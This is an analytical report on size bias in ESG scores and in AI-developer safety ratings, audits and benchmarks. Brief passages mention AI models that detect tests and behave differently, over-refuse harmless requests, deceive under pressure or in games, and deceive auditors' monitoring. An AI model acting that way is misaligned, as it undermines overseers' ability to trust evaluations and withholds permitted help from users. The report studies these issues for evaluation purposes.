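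Funken (2022), in *Theory and Empirical Evidence on the Accuracy of ESG Metrics*, analyzed the entire Refinitiv database, which held 83,827 yearly observations of up to 11,792 companies from 2002 to 2021. He concluded that severe size and transparency biases affected at least 75.1% of all yearly scores. That figure is the share of scores affected, not the share of a typical score that comes from size or the share of companies that would get a different letter grade without the bias. Funken attributes the problem to large companies having more information available about them, because they face more reporting duties and public attention, and to a scoring method that assigns the worst possible performance wherever information is missing.

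Results for other agencies are more mixed. Gregory (2024), in *The influence of firm size on ESG score controlling for ratings agency*, found a positive relationship between size and score at every agency, but its strength varied, and it was not statistically significant in many industries when each agency was analyzed separately. Splitting the data this finely leaves fewer companies in each group, which makes a real effect harder to detect. A simpler analysis of 4,525 American companies, *Evaluating ESG performance* (2024), also found that larger companies scored higher.

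LSEG's own researchers report the same pattern. *Introducing the LSEG ESG Scores*, by Dodsworth, Schlich and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.4 between scores and market value across 2,620 large and mid-sized companies. The correlation was positive in all ten economic sectors, from 0.3 in finance to 0.6 in healthcare. A correlation of 0.4 means that size accounts for about 16% of the variation in scores. The sample had no small companies, so the correlation for the whole market could well be higher.

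### Bad news about large companies

Journalists write more about large companies, which gives raters more scandals to find. A wage dispute at a global retailer may make headlines in several countries, while the same dispute at a regional chain may go unreported. Scores that count controversies can therefore be biased against large companies. *Investor Bias in ESG Ratings* (Lukács and Tóth, 2025), a review of the research, reports that scores are more reliable for companies in countries with extensive media coverage, such as France, Britain and the United States.

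LSEG tracks 23 kinds of controversy and keeps them in a separate score. A company with none gets 100. For the others, LSEG multiplies the number of controversies by a weight that depends on market value (presumably in dollars) and then ranks companies within their industry.

| Market value | Weight per controversy |
|---|---|
| 10 billion or more | 0.33 |
| 2 billion to 10 billion | 0.67 |
| Under 2 billion | 1 |

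Three scandals at a large company thus count about as much as one at a small company. If the controversy score is lower than the ESG score, LSEG averages the two into a combined score. If it is higher, the combined score equals the ESG score. In LSEG's example, one utility with an ESG score of 64 and a controversy score of 25 gets a combined score of 44.

The weights are crude. A company with three controversies and a market value just under 10 billion has a weighted total of 2.0, which drops to 1.0 if its shares rise slightly. Above 10 billion, size makes no further difference. The weighting also rests on the assumption that large companies have more controversies only because they are more visible. If they cause more harm because they have more factories and workers, dividing their controversy count by three hides some of that harm.

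This adjustment was the only change that Refinitiv's press release listed under the heading "Company size bias". It reduced a bias against large companies in the combined score but didn't change the ESG score, where large companies have an advantage. Refinitiv announced at the same time that it would start scoring missing items as zero, which favored companies that report a lot. Both changes helped large companies, which may be why outside researchers still found a size bias after Refinitiv said it had dealt with one.

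LSEG's newest scores use a regression instead of the three size classes. LSEG estimates how the controversy score changes with company size and removes that effect, which avoids the sudden jump at 10 billion. This adjustment still cannot separate extra news coverage from extra harm.

### Do large companies deserve their scores?

One good reason to expect large companies to behave better in some respects is economies of scale. Suppose a proper environmental management system costs any company $200,000 a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $100 million in sales and 0.002% for one with $10 billion. The larger company can also afford specialists in worker safety or pollution control whom the smaller one could not keep busy.

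Public pressure is another possible explanation for larger companies' higher scores. Campaigners, investors and governments watch large companies more closely, and a large company has more to lose from a boycott. Drempetic, Klein and Zwergel explained their results by organizational legitimacy, the idea that a company needs society's approval to operate and so conforms to what society expects. This explanation is consistent with the scores reflecting either better conduct or better reporting, because a company can seek approval by cutting its emissions or by publishing a polished report about them.

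Gregory doubts the legitimacy explanation because the strength of the size effect differs between agencies. He reasons that if large companies simply behaved better, agencies should detect this to a similar degree. The argument has some force, but the effect could also differ because agencies measure different things. Pressure might improve a company's climate policy but do little for its treatment of shareholders, and an agency that gave more weight to climate would then find a stronger size effect.

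A more direct test is whether high scores predict fewer problems. Funken compared scores with 31,963 appearances of companies in news articles about controversial conduct. He also compared them with idiosyncratic volatility, the part of a share price's movement that the wider market does not explain, which he used as a sign of trouble specific to the company. He found no lasting link between the scores and either measure. This counts against the view that large companies have earned their higher scores, but it is not decisive, because news reports over-represent large companies and share prices move for many reasons unrelated to ESG.

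The size studies alone cannot show how much of the link between company size and ESG ratings is bias because, like the correlations for AI developers, they mix size bias with real differences in practice. Controlling for reporting resources, such as a CSR committee, is meant to separate the two, but a committee may write reports, improve conduct or do both. If it does both, the control removes some deserved points along with the undeserved ones.

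### Scores built on impact

If disclosure causes size bias, ratings that depend less on it should show less bias. He and colleagues tested this using the Dutch asset manager Robeco's scores for 3,973 companies. Robeco rates companies from -3 to +3 on their effect on the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), such as clean water and decent work. It looks first at what a company sells, then at how it operates, and then at any scandals. A supplier of clean water starts with a positive score and a coal company with a negative one, regardless of how much they publish.

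The table converts the results to a 100-point scale and shows the change in score that goes with a tenfold increase in size.

| Measure of size | Refinitiv ESG score | Robeco SDG score | Robeco SDG score without scandals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | +6.0 | -1.5 | 0.0 |
| Total assets | +8.6 | -2.5 | -1.2 |
| Market value | +5.5 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Revenue | +8.2 | -2.2 | -0.4 |

Large companies scored clearly higher than small ones on ESG and slightly lower on SDG. Most of the SDG gap disappeared when scandals were left out, as one would expect if large companies attract more bad news. A company's resources for reporting had no significant effect on its SDG score.

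He and colleagues repeated the test with 2023 data from another provider, MSCI, for about 2,600 companies. A tenfold increase in total assets was associated with an SDG score 1.2 points lower and an ESG score 2.7 points higher, although the ESG result was significant only after they controlled for whether a company was in a developed market. The two providers' SDG scores correlate only weakly, yet neither is higher for larger companies.

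All three authors list Robeco as an affiliation, and Robeco has an interest in showing that its scores are better than its competitors'. Researchers can use the scores for free, so others can check the result.

The correlation between the ESG and SDG scores was -0.02, so the SDG score measures something different rather than correcting the ESG score. It mostly reflects the kind of business a company is in. A score's lack of correlation with size would prove that it is unbiased only if large and small companies actually had the same impact on average, which nobody has established.

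Robeco's way of combining the 17 goals may also work against large companies. If a company has a negative score on any goal, its lowest score becomes its total. Suppose each line of business independently has a 10% chance of earning a negative mark. A company with one line then has a 10% chance of a negative total, and a company with five has a 41% chance (1 - 0.9⁵). A company with no negative marks gets its highest score as its total, so having more lines can also help. He and colleagues overstate their findings when they say their results dispel the notion that size drives sustainability performance, but the results show that a rating can cover thousands of companies without giving large ones an advantage.

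### Attempts to remove the bias

The simplest remedy is to subtract the effect of size from the scores. Dobrick and colleagues proposed a correction factor for investors who use Refinitiv's data, and Mirova argues that Refinitiv should apply the correction itself. With a slope of 5.8 points per unit, a company ten times as large as the average would lose about 13 points, and one a tenth as large would gain about 13. The correction also removes whatever part of their lead large companies have earned. That may not matter to an investor who wants to avoid tilting a fund toward large companies, but it is a problem for someone who wants to know which company pollutes less.

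Funken compared companies of similar size. He sorted them into ten groups and standardized each score within its group:

adjusted score = (score - group average) / standard deviation of the group

A small company that scores 45 in a group averaging 35 then does better than a giant that scores 65 in a group averaging 70. Funken also gave more weight to the ESG categories that had tracked company-specific risk in the past. When he corrected for size and transparency biases as well, the scores became consistently better at indicating which companies would have controversies.

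This is the best evidence that removing the size effect makes a score more accurate, but part of the improvement could be automatic. Large companies have high scores and also appear in more scandals because they get more news coverage, so high scores seem to predict scandals. Taking size out of the scores removes this misleading pattern even if it adds no information about conduct. The test is convincing only to the extent that the analysis also accounts for the effect of size on news coverage.

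LSEG has gone further and rebuilt its scores using 193 indicators in twelve themes, each scored from 0 to 5. The new version compares performance with fixed standards or with similar companies where the data allow. To discourage empty reporting, LSEG caps a company's score at 3 on most themes unless the company meets a demanding requirement. For health and safety, it must report two years without an employee's death. The caps limit the scores of about 7% of companies on an average theme.

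The redesign did not change the overall correlation with company size. Dodsworth and colleagues found a correlation of 0.4 for the new score and for both of the older scores it is meant to replace. The new score's correlations by area are 0.3 for environmental and social matters and 0.5 for governance. The caps may not help small companies much, because they also depend on disclosure. A small company with no deaths cannot score above 3 for health and safety if it publishes no figures. About 36% of the large and mid-sized companies in the sample did not disclose deaths, and the share among small companies is probably higher.

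### Which conditions hold for AI developers

The main cause of size bias in ESG scores is also present in the AI ratings, since all three main raters rely heavily on what companies publish and usually give lower scores for practices that companies don't disclose. Nobody knows what share of the AI developers that don't disclose a practice actually follow it, or therefore how inaccurate their scores of zero are.

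The AI raters do not share every feature of the ESG method, however. They do not rank companies by percentile, so a developer that discloses nothing does not score even lower when its rivals publish more. They also do more to find evidence. LSEG's collectors follow fixed rules and have no discretion, while the Transparency Index team searches widely and accepts corrections from companies. This should help a small developer that has published something useful in an obscure place, but not one that has written nothing down.

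ESG ratings differ from AI safety ratings most in the companies they cover. ESG databases include thousands of ordinary firms for which a sustainability report is a real expense, while most rated AI developers are worth more than $10 billion. The size classes LSEG uses to weight controversies would put Mistral in the same class as Alphabet. A company that large can afford to document its safety practices, so if it doesn't, the reason is more likely to be secrecy, competition or low priority than a lack of money. The ESG mechanism therefore applies best to the few small companies in the ratings, such as Magic and Cohere, though Writer and AI21 Labs are also small and did well on the Transparency Index.

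An effect as strong as the one in LSEG's scores could easily go unnoticed among AI developers. With the twelve companies SaferAI rates, a researcher would detect a true correlation of 0.4 only about a quarter of the time. Five of the six intervals calculated earlier for the correlation between AI ratings and company value include 0.4. The exception is for SaferAI's eight most valuable companies, where the ESG mechanism should be weakest.

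## Do the scores reward disclosure and effort more than safety?

Developers that cooperate with their raters score much higher than those that don't. In the AI Safety Index, the cooperation itself seems to explain little of that gap, because the gap is almost as wide on subjects the raters did not ask about. Effort has a clearer effect on Transparency Index scores, and skilled drafting probably raises scores for safety frameworks. Checking whether a well-documented developer is also safe requires access to its internal records.

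### Answering the survey

Five companies answered the survey for the latest AI Safety Index, and they hold the top five places. The four that did not answer hold the bottom four. There are 126 ways to choose five companies out of nine:

9! / (5! × 4!) = 126

If answering had nothing to do with grades, every possible split would be equally likely, and this one would occur 0.8% of the time. That figure depends on Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud. If the two swapped places, a split at least as clean as the resulting one would occur 1.6% of the time.

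The companies that answered averaged 1.83 grade points and the others 0.58, a gap of 1.25. Part of the gap is automatic, because answering is one of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain. If reviewers weighted those ten equally, moving from an F to an A+ on that indicator would add 4.3 / 60, or about 0.07 points, to the final score. That is a small part of the gap but seven times Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud, so Z.ai may have placed fifth because it replied.

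Companies that answer the survey also give reviewers more to grade. Sixteen of the questions concern whistleblowing, and according to the Future of Life Institute, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind and Meta shared details in their answers or had published something related, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. Reviewers have almost no evidence about whistleblowing at a company that neither publishes a policy nor answers the survey.

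This extra evidence probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because the gap barely shrinks on subjects outside the survey. The survey has sections on whistleblowing, outside testing, the use of models inside the company, and safety practices and teams, but none on the subjects of the Current Harms domain, such as benchmark results and user privacy. With letter grades converted to points, the companies that answered average 1.82 in that domain and the others 0.60, a gap of 1.22, which is almost as wide as the overall one. In Governance and Accountability, which includes whistleblowing, the gap is about 1.4. The survey may therefore have added a little to the gap in governance, but it cannot explain why the companies that replied also did better on tests run by outsiders.

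Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are the closest to a matched pair. Both are Chinese, neither has published a safety framework, and they have the same letter grade in five of the six domains. Of the two, only Z.ai answered the survey, yet Alibaba Cloud has the better grade in the sixth domain, governance (D- against F). One pair proves little, but this one shows no sign of a large reward for answering.

Openness can also expose a company to criticism. OpenAI was the only developer to disclose how its outside testing relates to its internal use of models. It said outside testers had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, and the index recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use earlier. OpenAI still shares the top grade for risk assessment with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

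Most of the gap probably exists because the companies differ in ways that affect both their grades and their willingness to answer. xAI failed to reply for the first time since the index began, and it dropped from fourth place to seventh. Reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. A company that has lost interest in safety might well stop answering questions about it. Size alone does not explain who replied, since Z.ai is far smaller than xAI and Alibaba.

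### Writing a transparency report

The Transparency Index shows a similar gap. The seven companies that wrote their own reports average 54.1 points, compared with 25.0 for the six whose reports the index team compiled. If the 13 companies were split at random into groups of seven and six, the group of seven would rank at least this far ahead about 1% of the time.

IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs account for much of the difference. The other four companies that wrote reports (Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta) average 36.5 points, and Anthropic outscored all four without writing one. Anthropic and DeepSeek, which both engaged with the team about their draft scores, average 39 points. The other four companies without their own reports average 18.

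One of the two explanations Wan and colleagues offer is that a company that writes its own report can reveal facts outsiders could not have found, such as how it organizes the staff who build its models. For 59% of the indicators on data, computing power and other resources, only companies that wrote their own reports earned the point. The same was true of 17% of the indicators on the model and 22% of those on its use.

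The other explanation is that companies unwilling to write a report are less open in general. To check this, the team looked at six indicators that require a company to make something public, such as open model weights or terms of use. Writing a report doesn't raise a company's score on these, because the team could find the material anyway. Companies that wrote reports still averaged 4.6 points out of 6, compared with 3.5 for the others.

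That is a difference of 18 percentage points, compared with 29 for the whole index. If general openness mattered equally for every indicator, it would explain about 18 of the 29 percentage points, and the act of reporting would explain the other 11. This estimate depends heavily on two of the six points, which every company earned for its terms of use and its change log. Leaving those out raises the difference to about 28 percentage points, nearly the entire gap.

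Scores rose by an average of almost ten points between draft and final versions, which is firmer evidence that effort matters because it compares each company with itself. Wan and colleagues conclude that companies' effort considerably influences their scores. IBM, which went from 64 points in 2024 to 95 in 2025, modeled the format of almost every answer on the team's examples.

In an index of transparency, companies mostly deserve such points. When they first wrote their own reports, in 2024, they published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. But a company can disclose more without changing its conduct. An earlier study of promises to the White House found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing by the end of 2024 about how they protect their models from theft. The companies had presumably been protecting their models all along, but in the 2025 index 8 of 13 disclosed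 such measures, partly because the team had asked.

### Which companies have time to take part

Reporting takes staff time, which could favor large companies. One company declined because it was too busy. Another declined because it thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a business that sells to other businesses, although the top three scorers all sell to businesses too.

Wan and colleagues don't say which company was too busy, so readers can't tell whether it was small. Five of the ten developers worth over $100 billion in the earlier table of company values wrote a report. Only two of the nine smaller start-ups the team approached did, Writer and AI21 Labs. Larger companies were somewhat more likely to take part, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple could have afforded the work and still declined.

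### Rating only the framework

SaferAI now rates only safety frameworks, partly to avoid favoring larger companies, which can publish more. Its 2024 ratings also counted research papers and the reports that companies release with their models. According to Stelling and colleagues, those reports vary in depth even within one company. The twelve frameworks average eight or nine pages each, which even a small developer can write.

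The narrower scope probably reduces the advantage of a large publications department, but it also removes most of the evidence on whether companies act on their policies. For example, xAI's draft framework set specific limits for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits on tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those limits. xAI broke no formal commitment, since the limits were only in a draft. But someone who read only the final framework would see that the limits were missing without learning that xAI had already released a model that exceeded them.

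SaferAI gives more credit for firm commitments, so legal caution can also lower a score. California can now fine large developers for violating their own frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows exactly what counts as a violation. Changing "we will" to "we may" reduces the risk of a fine but lowers the SaferAI score, even if the company's conduct stays the same. This might help explain why some very large companies, which have many lawyers and a lot to lose, score poorly on frameworks.

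### G42 and the value of expert drafting

G42 ranks third in SaferAI's December 2025 paper with a score of 24%, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon. Cabral (2025) reported the launch of G42's safety framework in February 2025 in *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern over regulation*. G42 says on its website that it built the framework with SaferAI and METR. In a press release, it credited the two non-profits with helping to shape its governance and its plans for reducing risk, and promised internal audits, yearly reviews by outsiders and a public transparency report.

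G42's best dimension is governance, where its 38% is second only to Anthropic's 49%. Seven of the twelve companies score zero on internal audits. The three other small companies (Magic, Naver and Cohere) average about 10% overall. If G42 would have scored like them without help, expert drafting added about 14 percentage points to its score, slightly more than the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This is an upper guess from a single case, because G42 may have started with stronger plans than the other three.

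The high score could be fair. People who know how aviation and nuclear power manage risk can help a company make better commitments, and if G42 keeps them, its models should be safer. But the advisers also knew what SaferAI looks for, and SaferAI later graded the text it had helped with. Neither the AI Safety Index nor the Transparency Index covers G42, so they can't be used to check the score. An outside researcher could check whether the 24% is generous by rescoring the framework with SaferAI's published criteria, but that wouldn't show whether G42 keeps its commitments.

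The case also complicates the link between scores and size, because a small developer with help from two non-profits outscored several of the world's largest companies. Large developers can hire specialists for this kind of help, but small ones depend on a few outside groups, which could not advise them all and still grade them independently.

### What an auditor could check

A rater cannot tell Birch, the hypothetical developer with good rules in an internal file, from a company with no rules, but an auditor with inside access could. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, which differ in how much auditors see and how much they must trust the company.

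| Level of assurance | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could catch | What the auditor would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with and without safeguards; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policies | Differences between documents and actual practice |
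| 2. Moderate | Several months or more | Some of the model's inner workings; records of decisions and computing use; staff from several teams | Carelessness; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring |
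| 4. Very high | Continuous | The whole company, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new ways of cheating |

An audit at the lowest level would only partly close the gap between Birch and its better-documented twin, Alder. The auditor could test both companies' models directly, and paperwork wouldn't affect the results. But the auditor would still take most of what each company says about itself on trust, so Alder's polished documents would still give it some advantage.

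At the second level, the auditor could interview Birch's two engineers, rerun some of their tests and find out whether the company had really held back a model that failed. The auditor could also confirm that the model under test is the one customers use. An auditor at this level would be likely to notice if Alder's staff ignored their own framework. Birch would still need some records, because an auditor cannot check a past decision that nobody wrote down.

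Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors, like raters, can easily focus on what is most visible. A company might have strict safeguards on its public chatbot and weak ones on a more powerful model that only its staff use. An audit of the chatbot could be accurate and still give a misleading picture of the company. This is a bigger problem at large developers, which run many models at once. At a small developer with one product, even a short audit covers most of what the company does.

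A January 2026 paper on AI audits described the first level of audit as achievable immediately and recommended it as a minimum for all frontier developers. It recommended the second level, which it estimated could be ready by the middle of 2026, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. By its estimate, the two highest levels would need new technology and might be possible in 2027 if investment began soon. Several of its authors work for organizations that test AI systems or could carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the idea, but the paper describes the limits of each level specifically enough for others to check.

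### Would audits favor large companies?

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at the first level would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and one at the second level $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would cost OpenAI less than 0.01% of its annual revenue, which was $13 billion in mid-2025. The same audit would add about 13% to the $7 million to $8 million that Writer spent building its model. The company's staff would also have to spend time with the auditors.

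A flat price would therefore burden small developers much more than large ones. But a thorough audit should cost more for large companies, because they have more models, data centers and decisions to examine. Small companies are also less likely to be among the most advanced developers, for which Brundage and colleagues recommend the more expensive second level.

An audit might also pay for itself. Insurers already charge less to companies with good protection against hackers, and Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that insurance, audits and customers' purchasing rules could reward careful AI developers in a similar way. They also note that investors tend to underestimate risk when enthusiasm for AI is high. A small developer could not count on recovering the cost of an audit quickly.

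A company's size could affect an audit's findings as well as its price. If companies pay their own auditors, an auditor may hesitate to upset a client that provides much of its income. Rules in other industries often treat an auditor's independence as threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its yearly fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below that, because there are so few frontier developers. The largest developers would presumably buy the most auditing and have the most influence over their auditors. At the third level and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

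### Required disclosure and outside auditors

Until recently, companies could decide whether to publish a framework or allow an outside audit. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that nearly all companies, including the three leaders, lacked a genuinely independent review of their safety tests. New laws will change this, mostly for large developers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the duties in California and New York, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) covers the Illinois audits.

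| Measure | In force | What large developers must publish or report | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety framework; serious incidents within 15 days | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Safety framework; serious incidents within 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California and New York | Yearly from 2028 |

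New York's law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law should make comparisons among large developers fairer, since all of them will have to publish the same kinds of documents, but it could make comparisons between large and small developers less fair. A company below the threshold does not have to publish a safety framework, and a rater who relies on public documents will mark it down for lacking one, much as ESG raters do when data are missing.

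Auditors may arrive sooner under a voluntary agreement with the federal government. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, would hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors before those standards are settled.

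All six companies are very large. The AI Safety Index already gives credit for independent review, so its next edition could raise their grades for hiring auditors and leave smaller developers' grades unchanged. Whether they deserve the credit will depend on how much the auditors see. The index's reviewers warned that audit requirements will matter only if governments enforce them rigorously and companies do not treat them as a formality. A rater who gave credit for having an auditor, without checking what the auditor examined or found, would be rewarding more paperwork.

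## Do safety benchmarks and incident counts pull scores up or down with scale?

Some safety benchmarks raise the scores of developers with more capable models, while records of lawsuits and other harms lower the scores of developers with more users. The AI Safety Index includes both kinds of evidence in its Current Harms domain, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. Grades in that domain follow company value less closely than grades in any other domain.

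### The tests behind the grade

Four of the domain's nine indicators are sets of safety tests that outside researchers run on the companies' models. Stanford's HELM Safety averages five tests, including HarmBench, which uses jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards); BBQ, which measures social stereotyping; and XSTest, which also penalizes a model for refusing harmless requests. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that break laws or company policies, using 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories. TrustLLM tests truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics with more than 30 datasets.

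The last set comes from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit. CAIS runs six tests itself and averages the scores into a Risk Index from 0 to 100, where lower is safer, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. The tests cover attacks on AI agents, dangerous virology questions, overconfidence, lying under pressure, and deception and harm in text-based games.

| Company | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS Risk Index (lower is safer) | Current Harms grade |
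|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 | B- |
| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 | C |
| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 | C- |
| Meta | – | – | – | – | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 | D- |
| xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 | F |
| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 | F |

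The Future of Life Institute collected these results in May 2026 and put them in the reviewers' grading sheets. Reviewers weigh them against the other evidence and grade on a scale from A (no meaningful safety failures) to F (widespread failures with minimal safeguards). None of the four sets had results for Meta's model, so reviewers had to grade Meta on the other evidence.

Some of the figures are doubtful. Google's model scored zero on BBQ, where questions have three possible answers and guessing would score about a third. HELM Safety counts only exact matches on BBQ, so the model may have answered in the wrong format. Google's published average of 0.87 covers only its other four tests and would be 0.70 with the zero included. Mistral's BBQ score of 0.14 is also worse than guessing, but it is included in Mistral's average, which would otherwise be about 0.8. On AIR-Bench, Google's average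 is lower than its score in every one of the four main risk areas, which is impossible, so at least one of those figures is wrong.

### Separating safety from capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as mathematics problems and medical exam questions. They put each benchmark on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and combined the results:

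capability score = sum of (weight of each benchmark × the model's standardized score on it)

Principal component analysis finds the weights that spread the models out as much as possible along a single line. That line accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results, so one number summarizes each model's results fairly well. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer.

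A small example uses four imaginary models and two capability benchmarks. With only two positively correlated benchmarks, both get the same weight, about 0.71.

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capability score | Safety test X | Safety test Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | -1.84 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 30 | -0.76 | 45 | 80 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 1.21 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 50 | 1.40 | 55 | 50 |

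Capability has a rank correlation of 0.8 with test X and -0.8 with test Y. Building a stronger model could by itself raise a developer's score on X, but would probably lower its score on Y.

Ren and colleagues found both patterns among real benchmarks. They treated correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
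|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answers correctly when the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get around safeguards | -0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Doesn't fill gaps with stereotypes | -0.37 |
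| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text-based games | -0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | -0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | -0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks the researchers studied were closely tied to capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety. As an example, they cited Google DeepMind's use of the clear BBQ questions as a safety measure, although the test's creators had included them only for comparison with the ambiguous ones.

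A safety benchmark's correlation with accuracy can depend as much on the metric as on the subject. Ren and colleagues used two measures of calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy because it also rewards correct answers. A measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.20.

### Newer models and the Index's own tests

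The models in that study, such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, are now several generations old. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found similar results for models released before and after October 2024. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more strongly related to capability than to one another. More capable models tended to do worse on the tests of privacy and unsafe behavior.

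The study is directly relevant to HELM Safety, which includes BBQ accuracy. The models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

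Desai and colleagues also found that models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones. Z.ai's model fits this pattern. It has the highest score on AIR-Bench, which rewards refusals, and by far the lowest on XSTest (0.46), which penalizes refusing harmless requests. A reviewer who relied mainly on AIR-Bench would therefore reward excessive caution.

*Safety, or Just Capability* found that results also depended on the metric in R-Judge, which tests whether a model can spot unsafe behavior in records of AI agents' actions. The headline score correlated at 0.76 with general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared correlated at only 0.16. A program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models on the headline score.

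The Future of Life Institute includes the CAIS tests partly because they are supposed to correlate little with capability. Ratings from Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, allow a rough check for six of the seven companies. Mistral has no Arena rating but comes last on all four sets of tests, so the table also shows the correlations if its model is assumed to be the least capable. Positive numbers mean that more capable models look safer.

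| Tests | Correlation with Arena rating, six companies | With Mistral added as least capable |
|---|---|---|
| CAIS Risk Index | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| TrustLLM | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| HELM Safety | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| AIR-Bench | -0.18 | 0.27 |

The tests chosen for their independence from capability have the highest correlation with it. That could be chance, since a random ordering of six companies would produce a correlation of at least 0.71 in either direction about 14% of the time. *Safety, or Just Capability* gives a good reason for caution, as it found a correlation of -0.64 between two safety tests with seven models but only 0.02 with 18. The pattern could also be real but have another cause, such as the developers of the best models also working hardest on safety. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that safety training reduced agents' vulnerabilities much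 more than general improvements in capability would predict.

### Capability can make a model safer

A safety score that rises with capability can still reflect a real improvement. A chatbot that knows more pharmacology is less likely to tell someone that a dangerous mix of drugs is safe, and the user benefits whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems cause fewer accidents, but they object to developers and researchers claiming credit for safety work when they have only built a stronger model. The Current Harms domain is meant to cover outcomes rather than effort, so it can reasonably reward safer behavior that comes from capability.

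Capability also creates dangers, and the domain captures few of them. CAIS tests whether a model answers dangerous virology questions, but not how useful its answers would be. Another domain, Risk Assessment, grades how well a company tests for dangerous abilities, not how dangerous its models are. Those abilities are growing. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that the highest risk score of any model rose 31% for cyberattacks and 38% for biology within a year. An index that counts the safety benefits of capability but few of its dangers will tend to favor the most capable developers.

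Good benchmark results may also fail to carry over to real use. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned good safety ratings under normal conditions, but every model tested did worse under deliberate attack. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reports that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If more capable models are better at this, their test scores will be the most inflated.

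### Incidents and the companies behind them

The July 2026 edition added an indicator for major safety incidents, based on public reports of serious actual or potential harm from a company's AI products. The indicator also covers how the company responded. Evidence collection ended on 3 June, before the break-ins by AI agents later that summer.

OpenAI's entry covers five cases, including two shootings in which the attackers had used ChatGPT and lawsuits over an overdose and a suicide. A large company's investments can also add to its record. Five of the six lawsuits in Google's entry concern chatbots made by Character.AI, a separate company that Google had supported and whose founders it later rehired. Google says Character.AI designed and managed its own models.

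Meta's entry shows how a parent company's size can affect a rating of its AI. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. The state had also made allegations about Meta's chatbots, but the verdict concerned its platforms in general. At $5,000 per violation, the penalty works out to 75,000 violations, which only a company with a huge audience could reach.

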